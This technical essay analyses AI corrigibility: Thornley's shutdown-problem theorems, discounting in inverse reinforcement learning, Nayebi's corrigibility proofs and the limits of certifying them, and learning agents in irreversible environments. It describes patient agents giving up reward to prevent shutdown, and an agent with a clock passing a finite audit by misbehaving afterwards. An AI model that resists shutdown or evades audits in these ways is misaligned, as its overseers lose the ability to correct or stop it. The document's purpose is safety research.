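In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult. The first assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button, so an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed tampers with it. But an agent that spends an hour disabling the button loses an hour of work, which might be reason enough to leave the button alone. The third theorem corrects this assumption by addressing how large a loss the agent would accept.

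The theorem represents a possible future as a list of utilities, which measure how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. In the future ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent gets 6, then 2, and then shuts down. Take a future in which the agent gets i at an earlier step and j at a later one. The agent is patient about this future if, for some positive numbers e, k and l:

- it would give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one;
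- it would refuse an extra e at the earlier step if this cost it le at the later one.

A more patient agent makes these choices with smaller k and l. The theorem has four further premises:

- the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available;
- it is indifferent between futures that have the same utilities and the same time of shutdown;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
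- its preferences are complete, so for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

Now compare this future with one that is the same until just before the later step, when the agent shuts down. By completeness, there are three cases. If the agent prefers to continue, it prefers giving up e and continuing with j + ke even more. By transitivity, it would rather give up e and continue this way than keep e and shut down. If it prefers to shut down, the same argument in reverse shows that it would forgo an extra e to shut down instead of continuing with j − le. If it is indifferent, both conclusions hold. The agent is therefore willing to give something up to influence the button in one direction or the other, and for a later gain of a given size, a more patient agent will give up more.

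Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. If it would rather find 101 facts on the second step than 50 on the first, it would also give up those 50 facts to avoid shutting down before the second step. The theorem has no discount factor, but choosing one makes it easy to calculate how many facts an agent would give up. An agent that adds up discounted facts will give up at most 100γᵗ facts now to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding 100 facts t steps from now. The last column of the table replaces γᵗ with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t).

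| Steps until the 100 facts | Most it gives up, γ = 0.9 | Most it gives up, γ = 0.99 | Most it gives up, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 | 50 |
| 10 | 35 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 37 | 1 |

The difference grows when the agent's future is endless. If shutdown ten steps from now would make it lose one fact per step forever, avoiding that shutdown is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) facts today, or about 3.5 facts at γ = 0.9 and 90 at γ = 0.99.

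Thornley argues that designers cannot avoid the problem by building impatient agents, because an agent must be patient to be useful. How patient a given γ makes an agent depends on the length of its time step. An agent that acts once a second with γ = 0.99 gives a reward one minute away a weight of 0.55, and a reward one hour away almost none. To be useful for a day's work, it would need a γ much closer to 1, and it would then give up much more to influence its shutdown.

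### Patience without a formula

The proof uses only the agent's willingness to make certain trades, not the geometric formula, so the theorem's conclusion is derivationally robust to the choice of discounting formula. An agent with hyperbolic weights also gives something up to influence its shutdown button, though the amounts differ.

Comparing agents with different discount formulas requires a more general definition of patience. In the economics paper *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) call one agent more patient than another if the ratio of its discount weight to the other's never falls as the delay grows. They prove that this holds exactly when the first agent accepts every later reward that the second would wait for. Between two geometric agents, the one with the higher γ is always more patient. But the definition doesn't rank the hyperbolic agent in the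 table against the agent with γ = 0.9. The hyperbolic agent gives up less for facts up to 33 steps away and more for facts beyond that. The claim that more patient agents give up more therefore applies only to some pairs of agents.

The geometric formula does matter when the loss comes later. Suppose the hyperbolic agent can give up 30 ten steps from now to gain 50 one step after that. Today the loss has a weight of 1/11 and the gain 1/12, so they are worth about 2.7 and 4.2, and the agent plans to make the trade. When the time comes, the loss counts for 30 and the gain for only 25, so the agent doesn't make it. A geometric agent would not change its mind. Thornley's theorem is about preferences between whole futures, so we can use it to predict what the agent will do at a later step only if those preferences last until then.

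The theorem also leaves open whether the agent accepts a loss to stay on or to shut down, and a more patient agent does not always prefer to stay on. Suppose an agent will earn 5 on this step and lose 5.3 on the next, and its operators can switch it off only before or after both steps. At γ = 0.9, staying on is worth 5 − 4.77 = 0.23. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about −0.25, so the more patient agent prefers to shut down. Quah and Strulovici prove that a more patient agent stops later if it can stop at any time, its only decision is when to stop, and stopping never has a negative payoff. They also cite older results showing that a more patient agent may not stop later when it can stop only at certain dates.

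The theorem depends more on completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options, than on any discounting formula. An agent that compares futures only if they last equally long can be perfectly patient about those futures and still have no preference between giving something up to stay on and shutting down, so patience alone does not guarantee the theorem's conclusion. Thornley is exploring whether training could give agents preferences with such gaps. These agents would still need a rule for choosing between options they cannot rank.

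Another possible way around the problem is an agent that intrinsically dislikes tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley replies that nobody currently knows how to check whether such an aversion is general and strong enough. Training might teach an agent not to block the button without teaching it not to talk people out of pressing it, and a patient agent would be willing to give up a lot to find a method of tampering that its training had missed.

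*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks whether the first theorem supports the claim that difficulty in shutting agents down would be catastrophic. It grants that under Thornley's conditions many agents seem to favour preventing shutdown, since they plausibly think they can do more good while running. The patience theorem adds only how much an agent would give up to stay on. An agent's willingness to give up 90 facts does not show that it could stay on against its operators' wishes, or that it would harm anyone by doing so.

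### Moving rewards without changing behaviour

Thornley's theorem needs an agent to be patient, but the exact degree of patience affects only how much the agent would sacrifice to influence whether it is shut down. The exact discount factor matters much more in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The analyst observes a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it, using a behavioural model of how rewards lead to behaviour. The model might assume that the person always acts optimally, or that she makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often. Either way, the model contains a discount factor, which the analyst usually has to assume. Studies that estimate how people discount disagree widely.

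Even with the right γ, behaviour does not determine the rewards. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a change to rewards that never affects which policy is best, which they called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential of s′ is positive, the agent gets an extra γΦ(s′) for entering it and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. That loss is discounted by γ, so it cancels the gain. Over an endless future, all these extra terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy starting there gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

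Suppose now that someone shapes the rewards with γ₁ but evaluates them with γ₂. The added reward can be split into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for γ₂, so it again adds up to −Φ(s₀). What remains is

(γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

This remainder depends on which states the policy visits. Multiplying Φ by 1,000 multiplies the remainder by 1,000, but the shaping still doesn't change how policies rank at γ₁. If two policies have different discounted sums of Φ, a large enough multiple of Φ or −Φ will therefore reverse their ranking at γ₂, however small the difference between γ₁ and γ₂.

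Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain the effect using three states and two routes. Here is a version with numbers. A commuter can reach the office directly in one step or through a café in two. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.99. R′ is the reward function R after shaping with a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −1 at the café and 0 elsewhere.

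| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home straight to office | 1 | 1 |
| Home to café | 0 | −0.9 |
| Café to office | 1 | 2 |
| Value of café route at γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of café route at γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.08 |

The direct route is worth 1 in every case. At γ = 0.9, it beats the café route by the same amount under both reward functions, so the commuter behaves identically under either and the analyst draws the same conclusion. But at γ = 0.99, the direct route is better under R and the café route is better under R′, so the analyst's conclusion must be wrong for at least one of them. Judging the result at the commuter's own γ of 0.9 doesn't solve the problem. The direct route is then better under both R and R′, but the analyst's method can return any of several reward functions that differ by shaping at 0.99, and these can rank the routes differently at 0.9.

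### How close is close enough

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an analyst with the wrong discount factor γ cannot be sure of inferring a reward function with the right optimal policies. The theorem holds for every behavioural model whose behaviour stays the same when the reward is shaped, including the standard models, and for any environment where actions make some difference. Skalse and Abate added that a nearly correct γ would presumably give nearly correct rankings, but left the question for later work.

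Their 2024 paper shows that this guess is wrong in the worst case. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If γ is even slightly wrong, the analyst cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, and most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

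An error in γ can make the inferred ranking of policies wrong, but not every parameter of a behavioural model is this sensitive. One common model includes a "temperature" parameter that sets how strongly the person's choices favour better actions. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst can get the temperature completely wrong and still infer the correct ranking, because the mistake only multiplies all the rewards by a constant.

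A wrong γ can be harmless if the analyst only wants to copy the commuter's behaviour. The analyst chose rewards that reproduce that behaviour when combined with the assumed γ, so a robot that uses both in the same environment will also take the direct route. The error matters when someone treats the rewards as a description of what the commuter wants, or uses them in a different environment.

### Bounds on the rewards

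The theorem is about the worst possible Φ, which may require extreme rewards. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.901 instead of 0.99, R′ no longer reverses the ranking, and reversing it takes a potential below −99 at the café. With a potential of −100, the commuter would lose 90 by going to the café and gain 101 on the way to the office. Rewards this large are strange when the direct route is worth 1, and an analyst might reasonably exclude them.

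A general bound shows how much this helps. Suppose every reward lies between −M and M, both before and after shaping. Shaping then changes no reward by more than 2M, so no potential can be further than 2M/(1 − γ₁) from zero. It follows that the remainder can change the difference between two policies' values by at most

4M|γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The values of two policies can differ by at most 2M/(1 − γ₂). As a share of this maximum, the possible error is 2|γ₁ − γ₂|/(1 − γ₁). If the true γ is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.901, the error is at most 2% of the maximum, so two policies whose values differ by more than that keep their ranking. If the true γ is 0.99, assuming 0.991 raises the limit to 20%, and assuming 0.98 raises it to 200%, at which point no ranking is guaranteed. The analyst needs to know γ much more precisely when the person is patient. Even with a precise estimate,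 the bound does not guarantee the ranking of policies whose values are close.

Another option is to restrict the form of the reward function. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are zero except on a single transition. A wrong γ then does no harm, but only because γ no longer affects which policy is best. A less drastic restriction makes the reward depend only on the state the person is leaving. This excludes R′, which gives different rewards for the two ways of leaving home. But Skalse and Abate point out that such a restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it, and behaviour alone may not show whether it does.

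### What more data can settle

If there are n states and m actions, the analyst has nm rewards to find. The probabilities of a person's choices in each state add up to 1, so they provide only m − 1 independent numbers per state. The analyst is therefore one number short for every state, and Φ contains exactly one number per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in a standard model with a known discount factor, behaviour determines the rewards only up to a potential. A better estimation method cannot change this because it is a fact about the model.

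Economists who study the same problem often supply the missing numbers by assumption, for example by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If the assumption is true, small errors in γ become much less serious. Suppose the analyst knows that the direct route and the trip from the café to the office are each worth 1. The analyst can also tell from how often the commuter takes each route that the direct one is better by 0.1. The trip from home to the café must then be worth 0.9 − γ. If γ is really 0.9, the true value is 0. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.99 infers −0.09, and one who assumes 0.901 infers −0.001. The error in the reward is no larger than the error in γ, because the analyst can no longer move reward between the two parts of the café route.

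An assumption like this always selects a single reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the selected function is still well defined but need not be the person's own. Fixing one reward function to make the problem solvable is a tractability assumption, and it becomes substantive when anyone interprets the result as what the person wants.

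Data can replace some of these assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two ways to estimate γ instead of assuming it. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that behaviour identifies γ if people have accurate expectations and their rewards satisfy certain restrictions. A 2024 result shows that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. Different horizons help in the café example because someone who looks only one step ahead sees a reward of 0 for going to the café under R and −0.9 under R′, so she avoids the café more strongly under R′. But the analyst can learn from comparing her with the first commuter only if both have the same goals.

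Experimental results are also less discouraging than the worst case. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate also cite work showing that observing a person in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

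Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically rather than geometrically, but correcting the formula creates a different problem. Shaping works under geometric discounting because each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor, so one number, γ, can cancel the gain and the loss at any time. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so no single number can cancel them at every time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the ambiguity generally remains even without shaping. For these agents, behaviour usually contains too little information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the analyst's model of discounting is right. The more optimistic result, that an analyst with the right γ can recover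 the ranking of policies from noisy choices, therefore depends on geometric discounting.

### The two roles of γ

A discount factor below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and it also sets the rate at which an agent trades later rewards for earlier ones. The commuter's trip takes at most two steps, so its total reward is finite whatever γ is, but a wrong γ still reverses the ranking. Thornley's agent gives up earlier reward to influence its shutdown even if it has only two steps left. Both results therefore depend on the rate of exchange between earlier and later rewards, not on keeping the sum finite.

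Setting the discount factor to γ = 0.99 only to keep a sum finite also assumes that a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now. In Thornley's theorem, the discount rate affects how much an agent would give up to influence its shutdown, but the agent would still give up something even if the assumed rate were far off. An analyst inferring someone's goals has to measure the rate or know enough about the rewards to limit the effect of getting it wrong.

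## Finite and infinite horizons: certifying that an agent stays correctable

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, presents a goal for which the best policy is corrigible, and proves this for one round and for several. The paper also shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay corrigible. This includes agents whose goals a hacker has replaced. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however. The finite horizon matters for both the proof and the certification, but for different reasons.

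### Five goals in order of priority

The single-round theorem uses a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the machine can also send the human a message. The agent's goal has five components:

- deference, worth 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts unasked or switches itself off;
- access to the off switch, with a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works;
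- truthfulness, worth 1 if everything in the message is true and −1 otherwise;
- low impact, with a penalty of up to 1 for changing a list of other measures, such as whether the power supply stays on;
- usefulness for the task, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these, and the weights fall steeply enough that the lower components cannot outweigh the higher ones. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the agent waits, its score is at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it sends a false message with the greatest possible impact and the task goes as badly as possible. If it acts unasked, its score is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so an optimal agent always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. A weighted sum can enforce this order only because every component is bounded.

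The proof does not use what the human knows or how rational she is, so the agent waits even when it has private information. In the File Deletion Game, it would wait whichever kind of code it had, and it could tell her which. But the agent defers here because it is rewarded for deferring, whereas in the original off-switch game the machine deferred because its objective was to help. Deference also does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves every proposal even though acting is worth −2 and shutdown −1.

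A 2026 workshop version of the paper corrects a convenient assumption in the earlier version, which measured the agent's impact against an unchanging world. The workshop version measures impact against how the world would have changed if the agent had done nothing. The single-round theorem keeps the same form.

### Several rounds

In the game with T rounds, the agent maximizes the discounted sum of its scores, and any sub-agent it creates inherits the same goal. Waiting still improves the current score by at least a fixed margin, which is 1 in the example. But it may lead to worse scores later, and the loss from this cannot exceed

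ε₀ = 2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B, so every round's score lies between −M and M. The theorem requires the margins for waiting, truthfulness and low impact all to exceed ε₀. In the example M is 20, so γ has to be below 1/41.

Other weights allow a somewhat higher γ. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 or less, depending on how the agent measures impact, but the priority order lowers it further. The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the three weights above it are larger, so the margin can exceed ε₀ only if γ is below 1/9. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards (cutting off extreme values). But if the same limits apply in every round, clipping shrinks the margin as well as the later losses, and γ still has to be below 1/2.

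Without a condition like this, the conclusion can be false. Suppose the human will switch the agent off if it asks now, but would approve everything from the next round on. Suppose also that only the deference component counts, and that it is worth nothing once the agent is off. Waiting for the human's decision earns 1 in total. Acting without asking earns −1 now and 1 in every later round. If there is no last round, that comes to −1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above 2/3. An agent this patient would avoid shutdown so that it can keep collecting rewards for deference.

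In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post about the paper, Nayebi answers a similar worry by describing the first four components as "local one-step tests". An agent that applied these tests in each round and ignored later rounds would wait at any γ. But the theorem's agent sums discounted scores for all five components, so it takes later rounds into account. The commenter who raised the worry replied that the challenge is to build an AI that is short-sighted in this way about safety. That short-sightedness is a substantive assumption, and the theorem uses a very small γ in its place.

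The theorem also allows for errors. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has avoidable impact in any of the T rounds is at most

C × ε × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the error in the learned rewards with how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and C grows as the margins get closer to ε₀. The bound is proportional to the errors, as Nayebi's post emphasizes, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, the last factor is 11 for two rounds, 11,111 for five and about 1.1 billion for ten.

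The growth is exponential because the theorem measures error by judging the whole plan from the first round. Round ten then counts for so little that a plan can be nearly optimal overall and still fail badly in that round. If we instead assume that the plan is nearly optimal when judged afresh in each round, the same argument gives a factor of T.

Another part of the theorem, about whether the human benefits, does not carry over to several rounds. Its condition requires the worst average usefulness in a round to be at least B, which is the maximum, and even then the error must be zero.

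### Why no algorithm can certify every agent forever

For the second question, Nayebi considers any agent in any environment and asks whether there is a positive probability that it will ever violate corrigibility. No algorithm answers this correctly in every case. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. The argument has four steps:

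1. Suppose that someone has a checker that always gives the right answer about agents.
2. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P one step at a time and otherwise does nothing. If P finishes, the agent disables its off switch.
3. This agent violates corrigibility at some point exactly if P finishes.
4. The checker's answer about the agent would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Since no algorithm can do this for every P, the checker cannot exist.

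P could be a search for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers. Certifying the agent would then require proving the conjecture. Simulating the agent for long enough will reveal any misbehavior, but no amount of simulation can confirm that the agent will never misbehave.

Nayebi's post says the result may be folklore. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a similar 2021 result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues about deciding whether an action will cause harm. Neither result shows that a particular agent is impossible to certify. An agent that does nothing is easy to certify, and designers can choose to build agents whose behaviour they can prove things about. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to such agents, and a hacker certainly would not.

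### Checking a fixed number of steps

If the verifier checks only the first H steps, the reduction no longer works, because the verifier can simulate the agent for H steps and stop, whether or not P has finished. Nayebi proposes repeating the simulation, adding noise to the results to protect private data, and declaring the agent safe if the noisy results show misbehavior in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Each run takes at most H steps, so for a fixed number of runs the computing time is at most proportional to H.

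However, the paper defines "safe" as a probability of misbehaving of exactly zero, and this test does not establish that. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs will usually pass. An efficient test for exactly zero could also be used to determine whether any assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true. Suppose an agent assigns random truth values to the formula's variables and disables its off switch if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly if no assignment makes the formula true. Determining whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and computer scientists generally expect that no such method exists.

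The table shows the number of simulated steps for three versions of the task. In the last row, the agent flips one coin per step and the verifier tries every sequence of flips.

| What the verifier runs | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent without randomness, once | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| A random agent, 300 times | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| A random agent, every sequence | about 10,000 | about 21 million | about 10³² |

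If the verifier sees no violation in 300 runs, it can be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves in less than 1% of runs. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs. The efficient result therefore depends on tolerating a small risk as well as on the finite horizon.

An agent with a clock can pass any H-step test by waiting until step H + 1 to misbehave. Nayebi's post recommends repeating short audits, each covering a few thousand tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. People can repeat these audits indefinitely if each one starts from the agent's actual state and they can still stop the agent between audits. But if each period carries an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 periods is about 63%. The method also needs an accurate simulation of the environment.

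The positive result depends on the finite horizon, because the algorithm works by reaching the last step. The horizon is a domain assumption in Musgrave's terms, so the certificate covers only H steps. It is not a harmless simplification, because the agent with a clock behaves well for all of those steps.

### Limits on memory and on inputs

Limiting memory also avoids undecidability, even over an infinite horizon. The agent in the reduction must be able to run any program, which may take unlimited memory. Suppose instead that the agent and its environment have b bits of memory in total and no randomness. They can be in at most 2ᵇ states, so within 2ᵇ steps they must repeat one, and from then on they loop. A verifier who has watched for 2ᵇ steps therefore knows what happens forever. With 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, so the question is decidable but may take far too long to answer.

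Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the same distinction. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle but can be intractable, while no algorithm can determine, for every safety condition, whether it holds in all finite systems. Melo and co-authors proposed in 2025 to make alignment decidable by requiring machines to halt. On this basis, the paper objects that a system that rewrites itself may become any of countless other finite systems. This objection has force against a certificate meant to cover every possible rewrite, but designers could limit which rewrites a system may make.

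*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) distinguishes feed-forward networks, which perform a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stop, from programs that can perform any computation. Deciding whether a program behaves acceptably on every input is NP-hard for the first kind and undecidable for the second. Agarwal notes that the NP-hardness result covers language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. Bounding the computation thus turns an impossible problem into one that may take exponential time. Nayebi's test takes less computation because it considers one given environment and accepts some error, while Agarwal requires a correct verdict about all inputs.

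Agarwal also proves that a verifier with a limited number of queries must sometimes fail to recognize an aligned system. In the example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 look the same to a verifier who tests no input between those values. A verifier who can read θ can tell them apart at once, so the example depends on the assumption that the verifier sees only outputs. Großmann points out that these hardness results concern the worst case, and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

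### The procrastination paradox

A system that rewrites itself could make only the changes it can prove safe and otherwise leave its code alone, so it does not need an algorithm that judges every possible rewrite. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents of this kind and finds that an infinite horizon causes a different problem for them.

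Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice with the same code at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will still be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it can do nothing now. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

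A comment under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this to recursion without a base case. Each step defers the task to the next, and none completes it.

To make the argument formal, the agent has to assume that whatever its proof system proves is true. By theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, a proof system that includes this assumption about itself is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that waiting is safe. An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the assumption cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also cannot justify obviously harmless changes to its own code.

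A deadline supplies the missing base case. If the goal is that the button is pressed by step N, doing nothing at step N means failure, so the agent presses it then at the latest. At step N − 1 it can safely wait, because its successor will press the button. This argument can be formalized because a proof system can consistently assume that a weaker one is sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of systems in which each assumes the soundness of the one below it. An agent that starts seven levels above ordinary set theory can justify seven rewrites before reaching it, which is enough for a deadline seven steps away, but an agent with no deadline eventually runs out of levels.

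Discounting also removes the paradox. If pressing the button t steps from now is worth γᵗ, pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most γ, so the agent presses it at once. Without discounting, pressing the button is worth 1 after any finite delay, and the value drops to 0 only if the delay is infinite, so the agent can keep postponing the task without ever seeing a loss.

Discounting does not ensure that an agent ever stops if the payoff for stopping grows quickly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes traps in which continuing always looks better than stopping at any finite time. For example, the payoff for pressing the button might start at 1 and double at every step. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, so the agent always prefers to wait and collects nothing. With γ below 0.5, the agent presses the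 button at once. If the payoff has an upper limit, any γ below 1 gives the agent a best time to stop.

### From every finite horizon to an infinite one

Any violation of corrigibility happens at some particular step, so an agent that commits none in the first T steps, for every T, never commits one. This does not provide a way to check the agent, because a verifier would have to check infinitely many values of T.

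For agents that act randomly, the probability of ever violating corrigibility is the limit, as T grows, of the probability of violating it within T steps. A single bound that holds for every T therefore also holds over an infinite horizon, but a bound that grows with T may be useless there. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. If the chance starts at 0.1% and halves at each step, its chance of ever failing is at most 0.2%.

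Sometimes a different proof can remove the dependence on T. Nayebi models gradual loss of control with a meter between 0 and 1, and assumes that a corrigible agent never raises the meter's expected value. The paper bounds the probability that the meter exceeds a level λ within T rounds by exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.5, this bound is 0.88 for one round and 0.99 for ten, and approaches 1 as T grows. But by a standard inequality, if a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. If the meter starts at 0.01, the probability that it reaches 0.5 is at most 2%, however long the agent runs. The finite horizon is therefore only a tractability assumption in this part of the theorem, and removing it strengthens the conclusion.

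Claims that something will eventually happen are different, as are the long-run guarantees in the next section. No finite record of an agent's behaviour can contradict the claim that it will eventually press the button, because it might still press it later. The same difference appears in a partial solution that Fallenstein and Soares discuss, an infinite sequence of proof systems that each trust the next one about claims of the form "for every ℓ, this holds up to step ℓ", where a computer can check each case. That the AI does not destroy the world up to step ℓ is such a claim, but that someone eventually presses the button is not. An agent that keeps to claims of this form can justify any number of rewrites.

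With a discount factor γ, comparisons between total rewards can take the same form. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after step T add at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) to the total, so a plan that is best for T steps is within that amount of the best infinite-horizon plan. For T = 100, the difference is at most 0.0003 when γ is 0.9, but it can be up to 37, out of a maximum total of 100, when γ is 0.99.

Later rewards do not fade in this way when the payoff doubles at every step and γ = 0.9. For every deadline, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then press the button, and this plan earns more when the deadline is later. But as the deadline goes to infinity, the plan approaches one that waits forever and earns nothing.

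## Reversible environments: guarantees for agents that explore

In most of the theorems so far, the agent knows how its environment works and only has to choose well in it. A learning agent has to find out what its actions do, partly by trying them. Many theorems guarantee that such an agent will do almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Their technical conditions often include the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, which means it can undo any mistake. Without this assumption, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every environment of a broad class will eventually run into any disaster that stays within its reach.

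### Regret and the way back

Regret measures what an agent loses by having to learn. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret after T steps as

Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy achieves in the long run, and r₁ to r_T are the rewards that the agent actually collects. A learner cannot avoid all mistakes, so theorists try to show that regret grows more slowly than T ("sublinear regret"). If the regret is √T, for example, the agent loses 1% per step over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million.

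An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Its diameter D is the largest expected number of steps from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. Strictly, an MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually reaches every state, but many papers use "ergodic" to mean communicating.

Suppose every room in the building from the first section has a door back to the corridor, and someone switches the robot on again after 50 steps on average. The longest journey is then from "off" to the office, which takes 52 steps, so D is 52. If the robot tries its off switch to see what happens, it loses about 50 steps of reward, however long it runs afterwards. But if nobody ever switches it on again, it loses all its future reward. D is then infinite, so an environment with a permanent shutdown is not communicating.

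The algorithm that Auer and colleagues study acts as if it were in the most favourable environment compatible with its observations. With S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is, with high probability, at most a constant times

DS√(AT log T)

Because the agent can always get back, the total reward it can expect over any number of steps differs by at most D between any two starting states. From the worse state, it could travel to the better one, miss about D rewards on the way, and then do as well as if it had started there. The proof uses this bound to limit the damage that a wrong belief about an action can do. Auer and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times √(DSAT) in some environment, so other methods can't remove the dependence on D.

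Theorists still use the condition. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) includes a bound that grows with D³, and the next section includes a theorem about world models that also assumes a communicating environment.

The condition excludes both states that the agent cannot reach and states that it cannot leave. Unreachable states do fairly little harm beyond slowing learning. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), an action leads to a better state with probability ε, which may be zero. An agent that doesn't know ε has to decide how often to try the action, which may never work. The paper proves that efficient algorithms without prior knowledge then cannot achieve logarithmic regret, but one such algorithm still achieves regret of order √T.

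*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the term "trap" for a bad state that the agent cannot leave, and gives an example with two environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at each step, and action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Suppose an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and starts with a with probability p. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the possible reward on average. No learning algorithm can do better, because the first action may already lead to the trap.

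One way around this example is to reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. Another is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent in a trap then counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would help. Even agents that meet this second, very lenient standard can be in danger.

### The theorem about curious agents

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the condition and considers every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. What happens next may depend on the entire history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a discounted average of its future rewards, so it cannot exceed 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability 1, its policy's value approaches the best value available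 from its current situation.

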